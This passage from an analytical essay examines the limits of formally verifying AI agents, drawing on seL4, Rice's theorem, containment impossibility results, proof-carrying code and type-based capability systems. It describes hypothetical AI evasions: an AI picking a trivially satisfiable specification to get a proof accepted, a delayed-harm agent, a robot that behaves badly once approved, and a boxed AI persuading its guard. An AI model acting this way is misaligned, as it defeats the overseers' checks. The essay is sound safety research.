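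These cases count against the strong reading of premise 1, that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of any substantial program. They don't show that proofs prevent most accidents. egdaylight quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". A proof that a program meets its requirements doesn't show that the requirements are safe. The defects in seL4 show that coding errors matter too, particularly when an attacker is looking for them. But requirements would be much harder to get right for an agent with open-ended tasks than for a kernel.

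### Who checks the checker?

Two of the gaps above, the checker and the specification, bear on the regress argument in Yampolskiy's 2016 paper. The argument starts from the premise that whoever or whatever checks a proof can make mistakes. This is true of people (Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors), and the tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found show that it is also true of programs.

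Yampolskiy infers that people can trust a proof only as much as they trust its verifier. This is right if there is only one verifier, but anyone can write another checker for a proof made of formal steps. Isabelle, the tool behind the main seL4 proof, minimizes the code that must be correct and can export a proof for a small separate program to check. A false proof then passes only if both programs accept it. They may share faults, as redundant programs often do, but two short checkers by different people still deserve more trust than either alone. A bug in a checker is also harmless unless the proof contains an error that the bug lets through.

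The next premise is that the chain of verifiers has no firm end. Usually it stops with a single human being, whose mind nobody can verify, and a checker that certified itself might do so only because of a bug. Even with a small checker, someone must still read its code, trust the computer it runs on and accept its rules of logic. But a small checker reduces the doubt to a few thousand lines of code or fewer, which many people can inspect and also rely on for thousands of other proofs. This is also an answer to De Millo and colleagues, because nobody needs to read the 200,000 lines if enough people have read the checker. The seL4 developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry first about its assumptions on hardware and unverified code, and the places where people have found bugs suggest that this is good advice.

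Yampolskiy's conclusion that no proof gives complete certainty does follow from the regress. But he also writes that probabilistic verification should offer "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". This is too strong in one respect, because more checking makes the proof more likely to be valid but doesn't test the specification or the model. Every checker takes these as given, so a thousand of them would approve the program that factors every number into 1 and itself. For doubt about the proof itself, however, his concession leaves the regress with little force. If people can make that doubt as small as they like, the remaining dispute is whether anything less than certainty is enough, which is premise 4.

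The paper goes further in the case of AI, claiming that nobody can verify an AI because an AI can itself serve as a verifier. This assumes that nothing capable of serving as a verifier can be verified. But a program that multiplies *a* by *b* and compares the result with *C* is a verifier, because it checks proposed factors, and it is even easier to prove correct than the program that finds them. Yampolskiy's own classification of verifiers includes such programs, which quickly check a proposed solution to a problem. If "verified" means "verified with complete certainty", no verifier can be verified, but neither can any other program. On either reading, a program's ability to act as a verifier makes no difference to whether it can be verified. Advanced AI may still be hard to verify for other reasons.

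### Proofs that AI systems write

Someone who has a reliable checker does not need to trust the author of the proof. Proofs from a huge, opaque and often wrong AI system are still usable if a small checker accepts them. This is relevant to the objection that verification takes too much work, since most of the 20 person-years behind seL4 went into finding proofs, not into running the checker.

Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checkable proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, whose tools find much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof itself. These figures are more than a year old, and the tasks were far smaller than an operating system kernel.

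Proofs that no program has checked can contain unnoticed errors, whether people or AI systems wrote them. Human readers easily miss a wrong sign in the middle of a calculation. A proof checker rejects it because the step does not follow from the one before. But if the wrong sign is in the statement of the theorem, the checker has nothing to compare it with and will accept a valid proof of the wrong result.

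The same division applies to software. Easier proofs could make it practical to verify start-up code, device drivers and the layers between verified and unverified programs, where many of the known bugs were. They could also make it practical to repair a proof after each change. They would not make the hardware behave as its model predicts or show whether a specification is the right one.

They may even make specifications a greater worry. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that a proof is valuable only if the specification and the program have independent origins, because otherwise the same misunderstanding can enter both. In the benchmark, the models received their specifications, but a developer who lets one AI system write the specification, the program and the proof loses that independence. The system might also choose a specification that is easy to meet, such as one that allows 1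 and *C*, because that makes it easier to get a proof accepted. People would then have to read the specification themselves. This is feasible for seL4, whose abstract specification is about a third the size of the C code, but nobody has a comparable document for what a general agent should do.

Even with the right specification, a search for a proof may fail. The developer cannot tell from the failure alone whether the program is faulty or the search was too weak to prove a correct program. A better prover will settle more of these cases, but no prover can settle all of them.

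## Why no algorithm can check every agent

A tool that could settle every case would have to read any program, always finish, and always give the right answer. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such tool exists for one simple question about programs, and Rice's theorem extends this result to almost every question about what programs do.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if a single algorithm answers it correctly for every program and always finishes. If no such algorithm exists, the question is undecidable. For example, whether a program has more than a hundred lines is decidable, because an algorithm can count them. Every such question is decidable for one particular program, because either the algorithm that always prints "yes" or the one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, though people may not know which. An undecidable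 question can still have a known answer for every program that anyone uses.

The halting problem, Turing's question, is whether a given program ever stops when it runs on a given input. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop a second later. Suppose an algorithm, the predictor, could always answer correctly. A programmer could then use it to write a contrary program, which reads the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. The contrary program loops forever if the prediction is "yes" and stops if it is "no". When it runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the predictor predicts, so no predictor can be right in every case. Many particular cases are still easy. For example, the proof about the four-line factoring program shows that it stops for every *C*.

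A semantic property of a program depends only on which inputs the program halts on and what it returns for them, not on how its code is written. According to Rice's theorem, every semantic property is undecidable unless it is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a solution to the halting problem. Take the property of factoring correctly, and suppose that a checker can decide whether any program has it. To find out whether some program *M* stops on an input *w*, someone could follow these steps:

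1. Write a new program *T* that takes a number *C*, runs *M* on *w*, ignores the result, and then factors *C* with the four-line program.
2. Give the text of *T* to the checker, without running *T*.
3. If the checker approves *T*, conclude that *M* stops on *w*. If not, conclude that it runs forever.

If *M* stops, *T* moves on to the factoring lines and factors every number correctly. If *M* runs forever, *T* never reaches those lines and returns nothing, so it does not factor correctly. By judging *T*, the checker would therefore solve the halting problem for any *M* and *w*. That is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

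Gumbau Mezquita gives the general form of the argument, which starts with a silent program that never returns anything. If the silent program lacks the property in question, any program that has the property can replace the factoring lines, and *T* will have the property exactly when *M* stops. If the silent program has the property, as it does for "never returns a wrong answer", the replacement must be a program that lacks it, and *T* will have the property exactly when *M* runs forever. A suitable replacement always exists because the property is non-trivial.

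### Jilk's theorem and a condition it needs

Jilk applies Rice's theorem to agents. The specification *G* is the set of acceptable histories, and an agent is always good if it meets *G*. *G* is non-trivial if it contains some histories but not all. It is viable if it contains the empty history, from which every agent starts, and if every history in *G* has an acceptable continuation. It follows that if *G* is non-trivial and viable, no algorithm can decide from an agent's program whether the agent is always good.

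To use Rice's theorem, Jilk needs one agent that is always good and one that is not. The good agent picks an acceptable action after each history in *G*, which viability is meant to make possible. For the bad agent, Jilk takes a history outside *G* and removes cycles from the end, one at a time, until the remaining history is in *G*. This must happen because the empty history is in *G*. The last cycle removed turned an acceptable history into an unacceptable one, so an agent that takes that cycle's action after the remaining history is not always good.

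Rice's theorem is about programs, however, so both agents must be ones that a program can implement. A program can implement the bad agent, which only has to take one particular action after one particular history and can do anything elsewhere. But for some *G*, no program can implement a good agent. Suppose that on day *k* an agent must state whether the *k*th program on a list of all programs halts, and that *G* contains the histories in which all its answers so far were right. One of the two answers is right each day, so *G* is viable, but a program that was right every day would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No program is always good, so a checker that rejects every agent makes no mistakes, and the question is decidable for this *G*.

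The theorem therefore also requires that at least one computable agent is always good, a condition Jilk does not state. Rules that only forbid things usually satisfy this condition, because an agent that does nothing complies with them.

A smaller flaw in Jilk's formal definition of viability is that it lets the acceptable action depend on the observation that comes after it. If an agent has to call a coin toss before the coin lands, some call is right for each outcome, so a *G* that requires correct calls counts as viable even though no agent can be sure of obeying it. Requiring an action that is acceptable whatever happens next fixes this, and is evidently what Jilk intends. The theorem holds with both repairs.

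### An agent that does harm late

In Rice's proof, the program *T* never returns anything if *M* runs forever. An agent built like this would freeze before its first action, and its owner would notice. Suppose people therefore accept only agents that always answer within a second. Even the repaired theorem does not rule out a checker that is right about all of these agents, because it shows only that no checker can be right about all programs, including those that freeze.

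Another construction does rule it out. Take any program *M* that has nothing to do with the agent's job, and build an agent that works like this:

```
on day k:
    run M from the start for k steps
    if M has stopped: do something harmful
    otherwise: do the day's work
```

This delayed-harm agent always answers in bounded time. On a computer that runs a billion steps of *M* per second, the extra work would take less than a second a day for the first 2.7 million years. If the agent saves *M*'s state, it needs to run only one new step each day. The agent is safe forever if and only if *M* never stops. A checker that could tell, for every agent of this form, whether it is safe forever would therefore solve the halting problem.

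The check is difficult because it has to cover the agent's behavior forever. A tester can find out whether the agent will do harm in its first ten years just by running *M* for about 3,650 steps.

The delay can be very long even if *M* is tiny. One Turing machine, a theoretical computer with an unlimited tape for memory, has only five internal states but runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. An agent built around it would work faultlessly for about 129,000 years and then do harm. A tester who had read the code could discover this in under a second by running the machine in advance. But other machines run for longer than anyone can simulate, and no general rule can compute, from an agent's code, how many days without harm would prove it safe. If such a rule existed, a tester could run *M* for that many steps and know whether it ever stops, so the rule would also solve the halting problem.

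Running *M* for long enough will expose an unsafe agent, but no finite run can show that a safe agent is safe. Proofs cannot always show it either. Suppose a fixed set of axioms proved only true statements about programs and could prove the safety of every safe delayed-harm agent. A computer could then decide whether *M* stops by running *M* while searching through all possible proofs, since either *M* would stop or the search would find a proof that the agent is safe. No algorithm can decide this for every *M*, so for any set of axioms that proves only true statements about programs, there is a safe delayed-harm agent that the axioms cannot prove safe. Stronger axioms may still prove that agent safe, so this argument does not identify an agent that every method fails on.

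### The harming problem and the containment problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which first circulated in 2016, is the best-known application of these ideas to AI. It defines two problems. The harming problem is to decide, for any program *R* and input *D*, whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans. The containment problem is to let *R* run on *D* if doing so will not harm humans, and block it otherwise. The proof uses a program that first runs an arbitrary Turing machine, which cannot affect the outside world, and then executes a routine that harms humans. This program harms humans if and only if the Turing machine halts, so an algorithm for the harming problem would solve the halting problem.

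The theorem rules out only a guard who never blocks a harmless program and never lets a harmful one run. A guard who blocks every program keeps everyone safe but fails to solve the containment problem, because some of those programs were harmless. A proof can establish that a program is harmless without running it, so Alfonseca and colleagues are wrong to write that a solution to the harming problem has to simulate the program. Their theorem does not depend on this claim, because it excludes every algorithm that is always right, whether or not the algorithm works by simulation.

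So far this is a result about programs in general. Even Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove it "only for arbitrary programs". To extend it to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine takes the state of the world as its input, can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and has a programming language that includes an operation that harms humans. They infer that predicting whether such a machine will do harm is as hard as predicting this for every program.

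If the inference worked, it would move the difficulty from the agent's program to its input. That would matter a great deal because engineers can choose which agent they build, as Melo and colleagues stress, but they can't choose everything the world will present to it. If a single, fixed agent ran any program it received and let that program use all of the agent's powers, no algorithm could decide which inputs would lead the agent to do harm. An agent that executes code from strangers with its owner's full permissions comes fairly close to this.

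The ability to run any program is not enough, though. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge objects in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers could build an AI that surpasses people at every task they routinely face without having it execute arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that people can carry out any program with pencil and paper, but have reasons for choosing the ones they do.

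Even an agent that runs arbitrary programs can keep their results from affecting whether it does harm. It could run them in a sealed part of its memory and display whether they have stopped, with nothing in its code connecting the outcome to a harmful action. This agent can simulate every Turing machine, yet the halting problem does not prevent a proof that it never takes such an action. This is true even if its programming language contains a harmful operation, as long as its program never uses it. The argument by Alfonseca and colleagues requires an agent whose harmful actions depend on the results of arbitrary computations, and their assumption does not establish that a superintelligence would be one.

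They conclude that, in the best case, people will have to accept a small but nonzero error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. These errors can all be false alarms, which makes them less worrying. A checker that rejects every machine it cannot decide about may reject many harmless ones without ever approving a dangerous one.

### Robots that never stop

The program in the harming problem takes one input and runs, whereas an agent keeps acting and observing, perhaps without end. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) deals with this by treating each agent as a computable function that takes a coded task and a source of randomness and returns the history of the interaction. It then applies Rice's theorem directly. This step needs more justification, because Rice's theorem is about all computable functions, including those that never return anything, and agents that have to answer on time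 may not correspond to all of them.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, accordingly prove a separate theorem. In their model, a robot reads signals from its sensors and sends signals to its motors in an endless series of cycles, each of which takes at most a fixed number of instructions. A property is a set of acceptable endless streams of inputs and outputs, and a robot has the property if every stream it can produce is acceptable. They show that no algorithm can decide from a robot's program whether it has the property, as long as some robots have it, others lack it, and two conditions hold:

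- A stream that violates the property still violates it after any finite period of idling is put in front.
- If idling forever violates the property, so does idling forever after any finite period of activity.

The proof uses a robot similar to the delayed-harm agent. In every cycle, the robot runs a few steps of an arbitrary Turing machine. If an idle robot has the property, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen take a robot that lacks it and keep it idle until the Turing machine stops, when it starts to behave as usual. If an idle robot lacks the property, they take a robot that has it, let it work until the Turing machine stops, and then make it idle forever. In the second case the harm comes from failing to act, as when a patient's ventilator shuts down.

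The first condition excludes properties with a deadline. For example, a robot that does harm in its first cycle violates the rule "do no harm in the first thousand cycles", but it would comply if it idled for a thousand cycles first. This rule is decidable because the sensors can send only finitely many different signals, so an algorithm can try every sequence of a thousand. The second condition excludes finite tasks. A robot that idles forever fails to deliver a parcel, but one that delivers it and then idles has succeeded. Whether a robot will deliver the parcel is still undecidable, because it could be programmed to do so only after an arbitrary program stops. The theorem does cover standing duties, such as always obeying the traffic rules.

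Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also consider a verifier that has the robot's program, tests the robot on inputs of its choice, and may use any method, not just an algorithm. The verifier must reach the same verdict whichever test it chooses. Their robot has access to the verdict and makes it false by starting to violate the property if it is approved and behaving well forever if it is rejected.

This resembles the problem of evaluation awareness, but it depends on the robot learning the verdict. Testers could try to keep the verdict secret, although an agent might infer from being in use that it has passed. Rejecting this robot is a mistake only because the robot behaves well once rejected. Rejection is still the safer verdict, since approval would have led to a violation.

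The paper also concludes that these results rule out "ethical governors", components that keep a robot from acting unethically while it runs. This does not follow from the two theorems, which are about predicting everything a robot will ever do. A governor only has to judge the next action. To contain the delayed-harm agent, it has to recognize the harmful act when the agent proposes it, not work out years earlier whether *M* will stop. Jilk thinks such a component should be relatively straightforward to build if an algorithm can decide which histories are in *G*.

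### Whether containment is only a matter of behaviour

All of these theorems are about what programs do. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that much of what people want from AI also concerns how programs do it. Fox uses "trait" for any feature that some machines have and others may lack. A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and otherwise it is syntactic. Rice's theorem makes every non-trivial semantic trait undecidable, but some syntactic traits are easy to decide. For example, an algorithm can check whether a Turing machine has exactly ten internal states by counting them.

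Fox thinks containment is syntactic, meaning that it depends on how a machine computes and not only on which function it computes. A contained machine must not reveal dangerous information in its output or while it is computing. Suppose two machines compute the same function and always give harmless answers, but one of them first writes a secret in its memory and then erases it. Only the other machine is contained, because anyone watching that memory could read the secret.

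Fox makes a similar argument about morality and intelligence, reasoning that both require speed. In one example, an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff and two kinds of collision. A program that took too long to decide in nearly every such situation would not be moral, even if a faster program that made the same decisions would be.

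Alfonseca and colleagues cited Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether a machine is intelligent or will harm humans. Fox accepts their conclusion about containment if containment depends only on a machine's output. Fox argues that if containment also depends on the process that produces the output, Rice's theorem does not apply, and whether an algorithm can recognize contained machines is an open question.

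This is correct about Rice's theorem, but a trait that the theorem does not cover can still be undecidable. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives, in a footnote, two examples of questions not directly addressed by the version of the theorem about which inputs a program accepts. An algorithm can decide whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776, but no algorithm can decide whether there is some input on which a program fails to stop.

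Fox acknowledges that syntactic traits can be undecidable, and even suspects that containment is undecidable. One reason Fox gives is a set of role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded the person guarding it to let it out in three of five trials. This is evidence that guards can fail to contain a machine, but not that no algorithm can tell whether a machine is contained.

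Mathematicians have also extended Rice's theorem to how programs work. In *A Rice's Theorem for Abstract Semantics*, Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2021) group programs by features such as their running time or the relations between their variables. They prove that if a set of programs includes one whole group and excludes another whole group, no algorithm can decide which programs are in the set. The grouping must meet two technical conditions. Roughly, fixing some of a program's inputs in advance must respect the groups, and one universal program must be able to imitate all the others without leaving their groups. It follows that, on a suitable model of computation, no algorithm can decide whether a program's running time grows no faster than *n* log *n*. Pérez-Acle extends a relative of Rice's theorem to everything an observer can see a program do, including operations that are not part of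 its output. These theorems show that examining how a program works is not a general way to avoid undecidability, though someone would still have to show that Fox's notion of containment meets their conditions.

Requiring agents to answer quickly makes no difference, because the delayed-harm agent already answers on time. An algorithm that could decide which agents are both fast and harmless forever would still have to determine whether *M* stops.

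Fox's condition about secrets has more force, because an arbitrary *M* might write anything in the agent's memory. If the condition allows this, perhaps because nobody can read that part of the memory, whether the agent is contained depends only on whether *M* stops, so containment is undecidable. The condition could instead forbid agents to run programs whose behaviour nobody has established. A checker could then reject every delayed-harm agent without finding out whether *M* stops. That would make containment easier to check, but only by restricting which agents people may build.

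## From arbitrary programs to agents built to be checked

The main objection to premise 2 is that engineers could restrict the AI agents they build, as they routinely do with other systems, and that limits on checking arbitrary programs would then not apply.

### Two claims that sound alike

Rice's theorem means that for every checker there is some program on which it fails. This does not imply that any single program makes every checker fail, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others.

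The second claim is false if a checker only has to be right. For any safe program, there is a checker that approves only that program and so never approves a dangerous one. But people would have no reason to trust this checker unless they already knew that the program was safe. They need evidence that the program is safe, such as a proof, and whether they can get it depends on the program.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, illustrates this with computer chips. Engineers make chips that multiply reliably by choosing designs they can understand, even though no method can tell whether an arbitrary system multiplies correctly. Likewise, a civil engineer only has to design one bridge that will carry a 30-ton vehicle, not predict which of all possible structures would. By leaving a safety margin, the engineer can say the bridge carries *at least* 30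 tons without knowing its exact limit.

Yampolskiy quotes Russell, who writes that the task is fortunately not to take some highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it. If it were, "we would be toast", because a machine treated as a black box might as well come from outer space.

CSER makes the same objection to the containment paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, pointing out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The examples so far fit this claim, since someone had to deliberately put a hard question into the delayed-harm agent and the Goldbach program. Alfonseca told Motherboard (2016) that it would not be feasible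 to ensure a superintelligent AI never harms people, but the article gives no argument for this beyond the theorem.

The objection shows that premise 2 does not follow from the fact that agents are software, but it does not show that anyone can build an advanced agent that passes a check. Unlike multiplication, an agent with open-ended tasks has no one-line specification. CSER grants that a program may be predictable in principle and still be too complex for anyone to predict in practice.

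### Verifiers that reject when in doubt

A sound verifier never approves a program that violates its specification, and a complete verifier approves every program that meets it. Rice's theorem implies that no verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete for a non-trivial semantic property. Engineers usually keep soundness and give up completeness, so their verifiers reject some programs that meet the specification, much as a conservative weight limit keeps some vehicles off a bridge that could carry them.

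A crude verifier of this kind searches a program's code for instructions that could do harm and approves the program only if it finds none. It rejects every delayed-harm agent, even those whose *M* never stops, but a developer can get approval by deleting the harmful line.

Many programming languages come with a subtler verifier, the type checker. A type is a kind of value, such as a number or a piece of text. The type checker reads the code before it runs and makes sure that the program will never, for example, try to divide a piece of text by two. Consider this expression:

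```
(if 1 = 1 then 10 else "ten") / 2
```

This expression always divides 10 by 2, so it is safe. A typical type checker still rejects it, because one branch gives text and the checker does not work out which branch the program will take. No checker could accept every safe expression of this form while rejecting every unsafe one. A programmer could replace "1 = 1" with "*M* is still running after *k* steps", where the user supplies *k*, and the division would then be safe for every *k* only if *M* never stops.

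*Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives another example, a function that applies its input to itself. The function does nothing wrong, but common type systems reject it, so they are "sound but not complete". According to the paper, this hardly reduces their usefulness. Some languages, such as Rocq, which is used for writing programs and proofs, restrict programmers further. A Rocq function may call itself only in a form that guarantees it will stop, so every Rocq program halts. But engineers also use analyses that are only mostly sound, and passing one of these is not a guarantee.

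A type checker has to work out by itself whether a program is acceptable. With proof-carrying code, the supplier of the program does that work. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, designed the method for an operating-system kernel that has to run code from strangers:

1. The kernel's developers publish a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may use.
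2. The supplier sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The kernel checks the proof against the program, and runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The kernel's safety doesn't depend on trusting the supplier or anyone else. If someone alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches and the kernel rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds and had to be done only once. The filters then ran faster than filters made safe by other methods.

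The main practical difficulty in 1996 was producing the proofs, which AI systems have since made easier. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an AI agent proved all 217 lemmas from RustBelt, a demanding set of safety proofs for standard libraries of the Rust programming language. Proof-carrying code is still incomplete, though, because the kernel rejects any safe program submitted without a proof.

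An incomplete verifier can be useful even if it rejects most safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every model of a program with three, four or five states, using the crudest check, which accepts a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The check accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. If this trend continues, it would reject nearly all safe programs of realistic size. Even so, a developer needs only one program that does the job and passes, and can write it with the verifier's rules in mind. Programmers who extend the Linux kernel with eBPF already work this way, since its verifier admits only extensions that it can prove safe. Nobody knows whether any program with the abilities of an advanced agent could pass a comparable check for the properties that matter most.

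### Safe programs without a proof

A verifier may also reject a safe program because the formal system it uses cannot prove that the program is safe, as happens with some delayed-harm agents. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any formal system that covers basic arithmetic and proves only true statements is incomplete. As Gumbau Mezquita presents the result, there is some statement that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

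The statement can be about a single program. Let *F* be such a formal system, and take a program that can refer to its own text:

```
for each possible proof in F, in turn:
    if it proves that this program never does harm:
        do something harmful
```

If *F* contained a proof that the program never does harm, the program would find it and do harm, so *F* would have proved something false. Since *F* proves only true statements, no such proof exists. The program therefore searches forever and is safe, but *F* cannot prove that it is safe.

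Pérez-Acle wrote programs like this against four simple, sound checkers. None of the checkers certified the program written against it, even though none of the programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps. Such programs are not hard to write, since each was only about 940 characters longer than its checker.

The argument that the program is safe is a proof, but not one in *F*. It assumes that *F* proves only true statements, which anyone who relies on *F*'s proofs already accepts. A stronger system that includes this assumption can therefore prove the program safe, though there will be another safe program whose safety it can't prove.

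Incompleteness of this kind seems to matter very rarely for programs that people want to use. The program above only looks for a proof about itself. Someone who designs a useful program normally has a reason to think it will work, and that reason is often the outline of a proof. When a tool finds no proof, it more likely did not search well enough. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (2022) distinguishes the two problems. A formal system may contain every proof that an engineer needs while the tool that searches it misses some, for instance because its developers designed it to be fast. Whether such a tool succeeds may depend on details of the program that seem unimportant.

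Pérez-Acle also measured how often ordinary programs are hard to verify. Sound methods were tested on all 483,641 programs with one to four instructions in a simple language. They certified 98.2% for the rule against a forbidden operation, without error. For the rule that a program's output must not depend on a secret, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status was known. In a second experiment with 2.2 million random programs, a 128-step test caught every known violation of the first rule. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical".

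These programs had at most 24 instructions, so they are poor models of an advanced agent. Longer programs were also harder to test. An eight-step test missed no violations in programs with four instructions, but it missed 30% of the violations in programs with 24. Still, the experiments show that a question can be undecidable in general and easy to answer for nearly every program in a large collection.

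### The chance of an arbitrary AI

Yampolskiy accepts part of the objection to premise 2. In *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy surveyed several dozen impossibility theorems and found that some have "implicit assumptions that limit application". They list Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable as valid only "under degenerate conditions", because it depends on self-referential orders such as "Disobey!". They add that the proof would also rule out perfect control over other people or oneself.

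Brcic and Yampolskiy nevertheless conclude that nobody can ever prove an AI 100% safe. One of their reasons is that deductive systems have limits, but a limit on what can be proved about all programs doesn't rule out complete proofs about particular ones. Their other reason is that AI systems exist in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows. This problem is more serious, but it has nothing to do with arbitrary programs.

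In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy supports his doubt that developers will design the first general AI for safety with a calculation. A leading machine-learning conference has over 10,000 attendees, and a safety workshop at the same conference may have up to 100, so about 1% of AI researchers work on safety. Suppose that each of them is ten times as productive as other researchers. Their share of the total is then

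(100 × 10) / (100 × 10 + 9,900) ≈ 9%.

Yampolskiy infers that there is at most a 9% chance that the first general AI will have been designed for safety from the start. That leaves a 91% chance that people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

The first weakness is that the estimate uses conference attendance as a proxy. It treats the first general AI as the work of one researcher, chosen at random with odds proportional to productivity. But the most capable systems come from a few large organizations, so the relevant question is how those organizations work. Someone who tests models at a large developer may never attend a safety workshop, and many attendees may have no influence over what gets built. The result also depends heavily on how productive safety researchers are assumed to be. It is 1% if they are no more productive than others and 50% if they are 99 times as productive. Yampolskiy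 offers the factor of ten as a generous guess, and a guess is not enough to establish 9% as an upper limit.

The 9% probability is also ambiguous. If designing for safety means paying some attention to safety, 9% looks much too low, because developers such as Anthropic already test their models for dangerous behaviour and publish the results. If it means building a system that a sound verifier could approve, 9% may be too high, because these developers rely mostly on training and testing, which do not produce such a system.

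The second weakness is treating programs "not designed for safety" as "arbitrary". A program is arbitrary in the relevant sense if people assume nothing about it. Developers who ignore safety still write programs for a purpose, in a known language and with a known structure. Whoever wrote the tic-tac-toe program may never have thought about safety, but checking the 384 games would still verify it. Even a developer who cares a great deal about safety may write a program too complicated to verify.

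Yampolskiy describes the arbitrary AI as coming from the "space of easiest-to-generate-general-intelligences". This set is much smaller than the set of all programs, and Rice's theorem does not automatically apply to it. Someone would have to show that it contains enough programs like the delayed-harm agent to make safety undecidable within it. Even then, a checker might fail on few programs in the set, as the experiments with random programs suggest.

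A weaker version of the reply is plausible. If it is easier to build capable agents without making them checkable, and most developers take the easier route, the first general AI will probably be unverified. But this is a prediction about what developers will choose to build, and it doesn't show that they can't build a verified one.

### Programs that nobody wrote

Trained neural networks fall between arbitrary programs and designs that people understand. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple operations, such as multiplying, adding, and replacing negative numbers with zero. People choose the arrangement of these operations, called the architecture, along with the data and the training process. Training, rather than a programmer, then sets the weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies by. A large network has billions of them.

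Russell's and Yudkowsky's own remarks suggest that this is a reason for concern. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Russell extends the warning about machines from outer space to methods that guarantee people won't understand the result, such as simulated evolution. Yudkowsky compares early hopes for neural networks to alchemy, and warns that researchers may assemble an AI from working parts without understanding how the whole works. Engineers can verify a multiplier because they know why it multiplies. They usually have no comparable explanation of a trained network's behaviour, even though they have its complete code, so their success with multipliers does not show that they could verify the network.

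Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying trained neural networks. A verifier can reason about a network's weights without knowing how training produced them. Suppose that a network's input *x* is between 0 and 1, and that its first step computes 2*x* − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. The result is always between 0 and 1. A verifier can compute such a range for each step in turn, ending with the output. This method is sound because the true output always lies within the computed range.

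It is also incomplete. If the output is the difference between two intermediate values that both equal *x*, it is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each value will compute an output range of −1 to 1, so it cannot confirm that the output stays below 0.5. In a network with many layers, this imprecision can accumulate until the final range is useless.

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and check the programs that it writes. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with a type checker for agents built on language models. The agent acts by submitting code in a restricted form of the language Scala. To open a file or use the internet, the code needs a value called a capability, which the agent cannot forge, and the types record which capabilities each piece of code can use. Secret documents arrive in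 a wrapper. The agent's code can process the contents only with functions that have no capabilities, so it cannot send them anywhere. If the code breaks these rules, the type checker rejects it before it runs.

Odersky and colleagues treat the language model as a possible attacker, so the guarantee does not depend on the model's weights. The trusted base is the compiler, the library that supplies the capabilities, the system that runs the code, and, in some setups, a separate local model that processes the secret material. In their experiments, agents could write code in this form with no significant loss of performance. An agent that contains an unverified network can therefore still have a guarantee about where it can send secret documents, as long as the trusted base works as intended.

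The guarantee covers only what the types can express. In one scenario, an agent has to compare secret contracts and summarize the changes. The type checker can stop the agent's code from leaking the contracts, but it would accept code that writes a false summary.

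## Finite machines and the cost of checking them

Hardware restricts which programs people can run, as type checkers and proof requirements do, because every real computer has finite memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. If it runs without new input and hasn't stopped after 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. An algorithm can therefore decide whether it ever stops by running it for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. If inputs arrive along the way, the algorithm can list every state that some sequence of inputs leads to and check whether any are harmful. This makes even the delayed-harm agent's safety decidable on a real computer, although it is undecidable on an idealized one with unlimited memory.

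But the number of states is enormous. Melo and colleagues note that a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, allow 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> states. They want systems that are certain to stop within a tractable time, and they suggest a limit of 2<sup>80</sup> steps. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take 38 million years.

They add that checking any computer takes a much bigger one, which itself takes an even bigger one to check. For the halting question, they are wrong about memory. A checker only has to simulate the computer and count its steps, which takes about twice as much memory as the computer has, but it doesn't have enough time to finish.

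### Agents that are certain to halt

Melo and colleagues nevertheless think that developers can guarantee alignment by building it into the architecture. Their paper, a 2024 preprint published in final form in 2025, represents human values as a judge function that takes an input and the AI's output and returns yes or no. For every input, the judge accepts at least one output. An AI is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every possible input.

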